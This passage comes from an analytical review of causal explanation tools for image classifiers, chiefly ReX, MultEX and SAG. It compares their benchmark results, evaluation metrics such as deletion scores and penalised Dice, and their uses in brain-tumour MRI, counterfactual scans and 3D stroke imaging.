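| ConvNext | 13% | 28% | 98% |
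| ViT | 5% | 10% | 31% |

On ResNet50, MultEX finds several explanations more often than SAG, though SAG more often finds five or more. With the other two classifiers, SAG finds several about twice as often as MultEX. So MultEX's lead at equal confidence is specific to ResNet50.

The tools also count different things as explanations. MultEX requires the original label to come first, whereas SAG requires only enough confidence in that label, even if another scores higher. At the 90% threshold, MultEX is at a disadvantage because it has to meet both conditions. But this probably doesn't explain SAG's lead on ConvNext and ViT, because the original label came first in at least 97% of the SAG explanations that Chockler and colleagues checked for those classifiers on ImageNet. The difference matters far more at low thresholds. When the threshold is near zero, SAG accepts almost any patches, and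 the original label came first only 1–2% of the time.

MultEX can also select individual pixels, while SAG's smallest unit is one patch of its grid, about 2% of the image. MultEX's explanations covered about 8% of the image and SAG's about 14%, and smaller explanations leave more room for others. In the 2024 experiments on VGG19, MultEX took 23 seconds per image and SAG took 26 on a machine with a graphics processor. Without one, MultEX finished every image within the ten-minute limit, while SAG finished only about half.

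The abstract of the 2024 version gives a comparison much more favorable to MultEX, 96% of pictures against 11% for SAG. For this comparison, Chockler and colleagues altered SAG to accept only sets where the original label came first. They still required SAG's sets to reach a share of the original confidence, but did not require this of MultEX. The altered SAG returned nothing for about 80% of the pictures. Unaltered and at its usual threshold, SAG found several explanations for 17%.

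In their SAG paper, Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two non-overlapping explanations per picture for a VGG network, but their breakdown shows 79% of pictures with exactly one and only 18% with more. These figures cannot both be right, and the 17% from the later run supports the breakdown.

On ConvNext, the share of pictures with several explanations drops from 98% at MultEX's default setting to 13% at the 90% threshold. This drop seems more important than which tool performs better. Chockler and colleagues infer that ConvNext needs few pixels to choose a label but many to be confident in it. Most of the separate explanations that MultEX finds are therefore enough to get the label but not the classifier's full confidence.

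Shitole and colleagues tested whether seeing several explanations helps people. They asked 60 students to predict which of two partly hidden versions of a picture would get the higher confidence. Students who saw SAG's output answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average. Those who saw a single heat map averaged 5.4 with I-GOS, a gradient-based method, and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, hardly better than guessing. SAG's output includes a graph that shows how the confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw the explanations without the graph did significantly worse than those who had both. MultEX's output is closest to the version without the graph, so it may not help as much as SAG's.

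### Does a high deletion score mean a poor ranking?

ReX scored poorly on deletion in the 2026 benchmark, and Chockler and colleagues attribute this partly to images with more than one explanation. Their example is a starfish image whose responsibility map has four peaks, each yielding its own explanation. The image gets a good normalised insertion score, 0.97, but a deletion score of 0.32, which counts as poor. A bison image with a single peak gets a deletion score of 0.10.

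They argue that revealing any one of the starfish's four explanations restores the label, so confidence rises early on the insertion curve. Removing the label requires damaging all four, which takes longer however good the ranking is. In the toy image, too, showing D is enough to produce the label, but masking any single quarter doesn't remove it. A high deletion score can therefore result from the image having several explanations rather than from a fault in the ranking.

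This is correct, but it doesn't explain why ReX scores worse than other tools, because all of them ranked the same pictures. The starfish has four explanations for GradientSHAP too, yet GradientSHAP's deletion scores are far lower (better) than ReX's. Chockler and colleagues reply that a tool can score well on such pictures only if its ranking is close to random after the first explanation, so that the deleted pixels break up all the other explanations at once. ReX's map keeps the other peaks intact, which makes its score worse.

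The benchmark offers some support for this, in a result the paper doesn't discuss. On ImageNet with ResNet50, KernelSHAP has an insertion score of 0.25 and a deletion score of 0.26. A random ranking would make the two equal, because masking a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of picture as revealing a random 70%. KernelSHAP's ranking is therefore probably close to random, yet its deletion score is better (lower) than those of LIME (0.33), ReX (0.34), RISE (0.37) and Grad-CAM (0.41). This suggests that deletion scores are a poor guide to the quality of an explanation.

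The likely reason, though, is that masking scattered pixels spoils the texture of the whole picture at once, whereas ReX and the other three tend to mask compact regions and leave the rest clean. This has little to do with how many explanations a picture has, and it would lower the confidence even for the bison. So Chockler and colleagues are right to distrust deletion scores, but two photographs can't show how much of ReX's score comes from multiple explanations. A better test would sort the benchmark pictures by the number of explanations MultEX finds and compare the tools' deletion scores within each group.

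### Necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler test necessity directly by masking some pixels and checking whether the label disappears. They call a minimal set that passes this test a necessary explanation. In the toy image, neither sufficient explanation is necessary, because masking D leaves A and C, masking A and C leaves D, and what remains is enough for the label in both cases. The necessary explanations are {A, D} and {C, D}.

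Each of them contains a quarter from both sufficient explanations. Kelly and Chockler prove that this always happens with a monotonic classifier, meaning one whose label never disappears when more of the picture is shown. If ResNet50 were monotonic, removing the label "racket" from the tennis photograph would require masking part of the shorts. ResNet50 isn't monotonic, so one would have to test whether masking only the rackets removes the label.

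In the toy image, {A, D} and {C, D} are each sufficient and necessary, so both are complete explanations. A isn't needed in {A, D} to produce the label, but removing D alone wouldn't remove the label. With a monotonic classifier, any two complete explanations must share at least one pixel, as these two share D, so separate explanations of the kind MultEX looks for can't both be complete.

The word "contrastive" has two meanings here. In logic-based work on explanation, it describes a minimal set of features that can change the decision when altered. If masking is the only alteration allowed, this is a necessary explanation. The command-line help for ReX uses "contrastive" for a set that is minimal, necessary and sufficient, which Kelly and Chockler call complete.

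They also add confidence to the definitions. A δ-complete explanation must reach at least δ times the original confidence when shown alone, and a 1-complete explanation must match the original confidence exactly (in practice, to four decimal places). To find these explanations, the program goes down ReX's ranking and makes two pictures at each step, one showing only the pixels chosen so far and the other masking only those pixels. When the first picture gets the original label with enough confidence and the second gets a different label, the program stops going down the ranking and adds "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches. It adds pixels with high responsibility if the confidence is too low, and pixels with little or no responsibility if it is too high. Like ReX's ordinary extraction, this method is greedy and does not guarantee a minimal set.

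Kelly and Chockler tested this on ResNet50, MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) and Swin_t (a transformer), with pictures from ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD. Each picture took about 6 seconds on the first two and 16 on Swin_t. With δ set to 1, ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete explanations. Lowering δ to 0.5 made the complete explanations smaller but more reliant on the adjustment pixels.

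The adjustment pixels sometimes lower the model's confidence. In the washbasin photograph, ResNet50's confidence in the label "washbasin" was 0.76 for the complete explanation and 0.60 for the full picture. The adjustment pixels brought the confidence back down, although ResNet50 also labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone. Evidence for a label is therefore not simply additive, which is a problem for any method that gives each pixel a single score.

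Kelly and Chockler also recorded the new label after masking a complete explanation, and measured its distance from the old one in ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. The washbasin became a "toilet seat". The ladybird became a "leaf beetle" and the colobus monkey a "guenon", both close relatives of the original animals. MobileNet wrongly labelled another picture "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, and masking the complete explanation changed the label to "moped", a much more distant category. Kelly and Chockler suspect that this odd result follows from the original mistake.

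The necessity test for a small complete explanation also avoids much of the problem with unnatural images, because nearly all of the photograph stays visible. This advantage shrinks as the explanation grows. A 1-complete explanation covers about half the picture on average, so masking it blanks out enough of the image to raise the same doubt that mostly blank images raised about the sufficiency test.

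## Explaining brain tumour detection in MRI scans

Medical classifiers often do well on a benchmark and then fail in hospitals. A common reason is that they have learned to recognise something that merely accompanies a disease, such as the characteristics of a particular scanner. Explanations could expose such shortcuts, and a black-box method can produce these explanations even when developers won't share their model.

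Brain scans are harder than photographs for methods that mask pixels. ImageNet shows dogs of many sizes against many backgrounds, whereas brain scans all show a brain of about the same size in about the same place. Masking a block may change the output of a classifier trained on such uniform images more than it should. The block also has no clinical meaning, since no disease produces a rectangle of zero-valued pixels.

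### The MRxaI comparison

In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) tested five explanation tools on a brain tumour detector. The study began as a preprint and later appeared at a workshop on explainable AI in medicine (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The 3,929 MRI slices came from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, at five US institutions. A radiologist had outlined any tumour on each slice. The detector, a ResNet50 classifier, labelled slices "tumour" or "no tumour" with about 91% accuracy.

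Blake and colleagues kept the 1,370 slices that contained a tumour, then dropped 118 in which the classifier had missed it. They ran each tool at its default settings, except that they set a budget of 2,000 mutants where that applied. The table gives means and standard deviations. A perfect explanation would score 1 in every column.

| Tool | Separate regions | Dice | Penalised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
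| ReX | 1.45 ± 1.01 | 0.42 ± 0.20 | 0.55 ± 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.08 ± 13.37 | 0.33 ± 0.22 | 0.41 ± 0.20 |
| SHAP | 11.96 ± 13.21 | 0.27 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.08 |
| LIME | 2.41 ± 1.95 | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.28 ± 0.17 |
| RISE | 2.64 ± 3.43 | 0.10 ± 0.12 | 0.33 ± 0.13 |

RISE did badly because its masks hid too little. Each mask covered only about 10% of the slice, and 77% of the mutants kept the label, so there were few failures to show which pixels mattered. With the random seed that Blake and colleagues chose, the masks also almost never covered the front of the head. Those pixels were therefore visible in nearly every successful mutant, and RISE often highlighted them.

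LIME cut each slice into about 40 segments, which were mostly too large and had no anatomical meaning. It masks each segment with its average brightness, but the images are so uniform that the resulting mutants were too similar to one another. SHAP masks by blurring, and no single blur size worked well. On some slices no mutant changed the label, so SHAP gave every pixel a score of zero. On others, its explanation usually included the tumour, but as one of a dozen scattered regions that a clinician would have to check.

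Grad-CAM, the only tool with access to the network's internals, usually found the tumour but also highlighted other parts of the head, especially around the gap between brain and skull. Blake and colleagues suspect that sharp anatomical edges confuse the classifier because tumours have sharp edges too. They also think the classifier is probably poor despite its accuracy, and that Grad-CAM would improve with a better one. A better classifier might therefore reduce ReX's lead over Grad-CAM.

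Several of these faults come from defaults designed for photographs. RISE might do much better with larger masks, for example. Blake and colleagues kept the defaults because clinical users would not know how to tune them. That is reasonable, but it means the study provides little evidence of how well the rival methods could perform if tuned.

### The penalised Dice coefficient

The ordinary Dice coefficient is 0 for any explanation that misses the tumour, whether by a few pixels or by the width of the brain. Blake and colleagues therefore devised a penalised version (PDC), which is the mean of three numbers:

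PDC = (d + r + DC) / 3

DC is the ordinary Dice coefficient, and r is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger. The third number, d, is 1 − E/E_max, where E is the distance between the centres of the explanation and the tumour, and E_max is the largest possible distance from the tumour's centre. Users can also reduce r to penalise explanations that are too small or too large, but Blake and colleagues did not.

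Suppose an explanation of 200 pixels lies inside a tumour of 400 pixels, and their centres are 10% of the maximum distance apart. Then d is 0.9, r is 0.5 and DC is 400/600, or 0.67, so the PDC is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.67)/3 = 0.69. Blake and colleagues write that d = 0 means the centres coincide, but their formula gives d = 1 in that case. The formula must be correct, because they also say a perfect match has a PDC of 1.

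When an explanation has several separate regions, its PDC is the average of the regions' scores, so a complete miss can score higher than a nearly perfect match. If an explanation covers the 400-pixel tumour exactly but includes one stray pixel at half the maximum distance, the main region scores 1 and the stray pixel about 0.17. The PDC is then 0.58, although the ordinary Dice coefficient is above 0.99. A 400-pixel explanation that misses the tumour completely, with its centre 20% of the maximum distance away, scores (0.8 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.60, which is also higher than ReX's average of 0.55.

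So the PDC, which ReX's developers designed, strongly favours tools that return a single region, as ReX usually does. But ReX also has the best ordinary Dice score, so it ranks first on either measure.

Part of ReX's lead may also come from how it searched for explanations, rather than from its ranking of pixels. For SHAP, RISE and Grad-CAM, Blake and colleagues added pixels in ranked order until the classifier gave the original label again. ReX instead placed a square over the area of highest responsibility, then moved or resized it until it contained an explanation, which kept the pixels together. Some ReX explanations have straight edges that cut through a tumour because the square contained enough of the tumour to get the label and the rest lay outside it.

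It is also unclear what Dice score a good ReX explanation should get. ReX looks for as few pixels as possible, while the Dice score rises as an explanation covers more of the tumour. An explanation entirely inside the tumour that covered 27% of it would score only 0.42.

The evidence comes from one dataset and one classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detector and reports a training set of 80% of the patients, so the detector had probably trained on most of the slices in the MRxaI comparison. The developers' 2023 preprint concludes that ReX outperforms Grad-CAM, but their later paper, *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2024), gives the same Dice scores and calls the two comparable, which seems the safer description.

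### Should an explanation match the radiologist's outline?

All of these scores measure how well an explanation matches a radiologist's outline of the tumour. A faithful explanation will overlap that outline if the classifier relies on the tumour. If the classifier relies on something else, the explanation should differ from the outline, and a tool that still highlights the tumour is misleading.

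In MRxaI, ReX sometimes highlights the patient's eyeballs. Blake and colleagues believe this is because the classifier treats eyeballs as signs of cancer. If they are right, ReX's explanations of those slices were correct, even though they counted as errors under the Dice coefficient. The researchers could test this by masking only the eyeballs, but they don't report doing so.

They defend the outline as a reference by pointing out that the classifier sees one slice at a time. A tumour can distort the brain's fluid-filled ventricles some distance away, even in slices that contain no tumour. They argue that the classifier therefore had to ignore these distortions and look for the tumour's brighter pixels. But one slice can show both the tumour and the distortion, and the eyeballs suggest that the classifier learned more than tumour brightness.

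Healthy slices that the classifier labels "tumour" would have been a better test of fidelity, because a tool can't do well on them just by finding a tumour. Blake and colleagues dropped all tumour-free slices because they had no clear definition of an explanation for a negative label. That reason doesn't apply to these false alarms, whose label is positive.

Another option is to add known evidence to the data. Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*, using a version of ReX for spectra, which record how a sample absorbs or scatters light at different wavelengths. They added artificial peaks to synthetic spectra and trained a network to tell the classes apart by those peaks, with 99.9% accuracy. The ReX version placed 56% of its total responsibility on the peaks, while the next best method placed 26% of its importance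 scores there. Its lead in overlap with the peaks was tiny, 0.10 against 0.09. They also filled the masked stretches with a smooth curve and some noise, which looks more like a real spectrum than a constant does. A similar experiment on MRI scans would test fidelity better than any comparison with a tumour outline.

### Explaining "no tumour"

ReX's usual definition of an explanation is useless for a negative result. With only two labels, ReX can find a non-empty explanation of "tumour" only if the classifier labels a blank slice "no tumour". But then the only explanation of "no tumour" is the empty set.

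Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), argue that a more general definition by Halpern can deal with absence. It compares the pixels with a whole collection of possible scans, not with one blank background. A set of pixels, with their values in the patient's scan, then gets two scores:

- β is the probability that a scan from the collection gets "no tumour" after one sets these pixels to the patient's values.
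- α concerns the scans that already have these values and the label "no tumour". It is the share of them in which at least one of the pixels is part of a cause of the label, meaning that it belongs to a minimal set of pixels whose alteration would change the label to "tumour".

Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so almost every scan from the general population is classified as "no tumour". Consider one dark pixel at a spot where another patient has a tumour. Nearly all scans with that dark pixel are negative, so β is high. Changing it and the pixels around it would typically change the classification to "tumour", so α is high too. By this standard, that one pixel explains why the patient has no tumour, which is absurd.

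Chockler and Halpern solve this by taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. One can also restrict the collection to scans in which everything outside the most suspicious regions has a neutral colour. This resembles how a radiologist points to a suspicious spot and explains why it isn't a tumour.

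They also suggest a simpler explanation, a "net" of dark pixels with gaps too small to contain a tumour. Tumours look light on these scans, so a dark pixel can't be part of one. If the smallest tumour were a disc 10 pixels across, a dark pixel every 7 pixels in each direction would rule it out, using only about 2% of the slice. The idea doesn't work for most photographs, because a cat, for example, could be any colour. It also relies on what people know about tumours, so one would still have to check that the classifier follows the same rule.

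Chockler and Halpern gave no algorithm. ReX's pixel ranking doesn't help much, since a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so every pixel is equally important. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) provides an algorithm and a tool, nito, and tries it on several medical datasets. Nito computes a template in advance from the classifier and the dataset, then projects it onto each new scan. This saves time, but much of the explanation then comes from other patients' scans.

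### Counterfactual scans

The 2026 work by Kelly and colleagues approaches negative results differently, by showing what would have to change for the classifier to report a tumour. The altered picture is called a counterfactual. Most methods produce one with a generative model, which makes it hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. Kelly and colleagues use ReX explanations instead:

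1. ReX computes explanations for the positive scans in the training data.
2. For a scan labelled "no tumour", the program finds the most similar positive scan and lists the pixel values in its explanation.
3. It places a small rectangle on the negative scan, at the location of that explanation or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. It moves the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the listed values, querying the classifier each time.
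5. If the label doesn't change before the picture becomes too different from the original, it tries a larger rectangle. After a success, it smooths the edges.

They tested this on 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, some of them wrongly. The best version used complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. It changed the label of 85% of the brain slices within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. It changed the label of 67% of the skin photographs within a much looser limit of 0.48.

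Two competing generative methods, a GAN and a diffusion model, changed the pictures far more. At still looser limits, they succeeded more often on the skin photographs, as did pasting in the complete explanation from the nearest positive picture. The GAN also turned different pictures into very similar ones, which suggests that it relied on one change that worked on every picture.

The ReX-based method copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so it produces a patch of altered brightness rather than a realistic tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and it would be useful to learn that a meaningless smudge is enough to make it classify a scan as "tumour". However, their experiment lacks an important control that brightens the rectangle without using ReX's values, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contribute.

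### Three-dimensional scans

MRxaI treats a brain as a stack of separate pictures. *3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to whole volumes, made of voxels instead of pixels, and the released version of ReX also accepts 3D data. At each step, 3D ReX picks two of the three axes at random and cuts along them, which gives four blocks and up to 16 combinations to test. Cutting along all three axes would give eight blocks and up to 256 combinations.

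They tried ReX on a stroke detector with 97% accuracy, trained and tested on scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people. The explanations depended heavily on the masking value. With a masking value of 0, the explanations lay close to the stroke lesion. With patches from a healthy person's scan, they lay in a part of the brain away from the lesion. Masking with the average brightness of the stroke patients' scans produced no interpretable explanations.

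Choosing 0 because it agrees with the lesion assumes that the classifier relies on the lesion. Navaratnarajah and colleagues don't discuss a specific reason to doubt this. The stroke scans came from one collection (ATLAS) and the healthy scans from another (IXI), so the detector could have reached high accuracy partly by recognising the collection. They aligned all the scans to a common template, which reduces differences in position but not necessarily in image quality. The explanation away from the lesion could therefore be the more faithful one. They illustrate the method on a single patient and leave a large-scale evaluation to later work.

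### No test with clinicians yet

No published study appears to have asked clinicians to use or judge ReX's explanations. In 2023 Blake and colleagues planned to compare the PDC with clinicians' assessments. The 2026 articles on spectra and counterfactual scans still leave clinical usefulness to future studies. Such a study need not be large. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) recruited ten radiologists from eight UK institutions to compare other types of explanation on cancer scans.

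Clinicians' approval wouldn't establish fidelity either. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. They tended to trust the advice more quickly when it came with a local explanation, meaning one specific to the image, whether or not the advice was correct. A neat outline around a tumour could have the same effect, so a useful trial of ReX would have to include cases in which the classifier is wrong and measure whether the explanations help doctors notice the errors.
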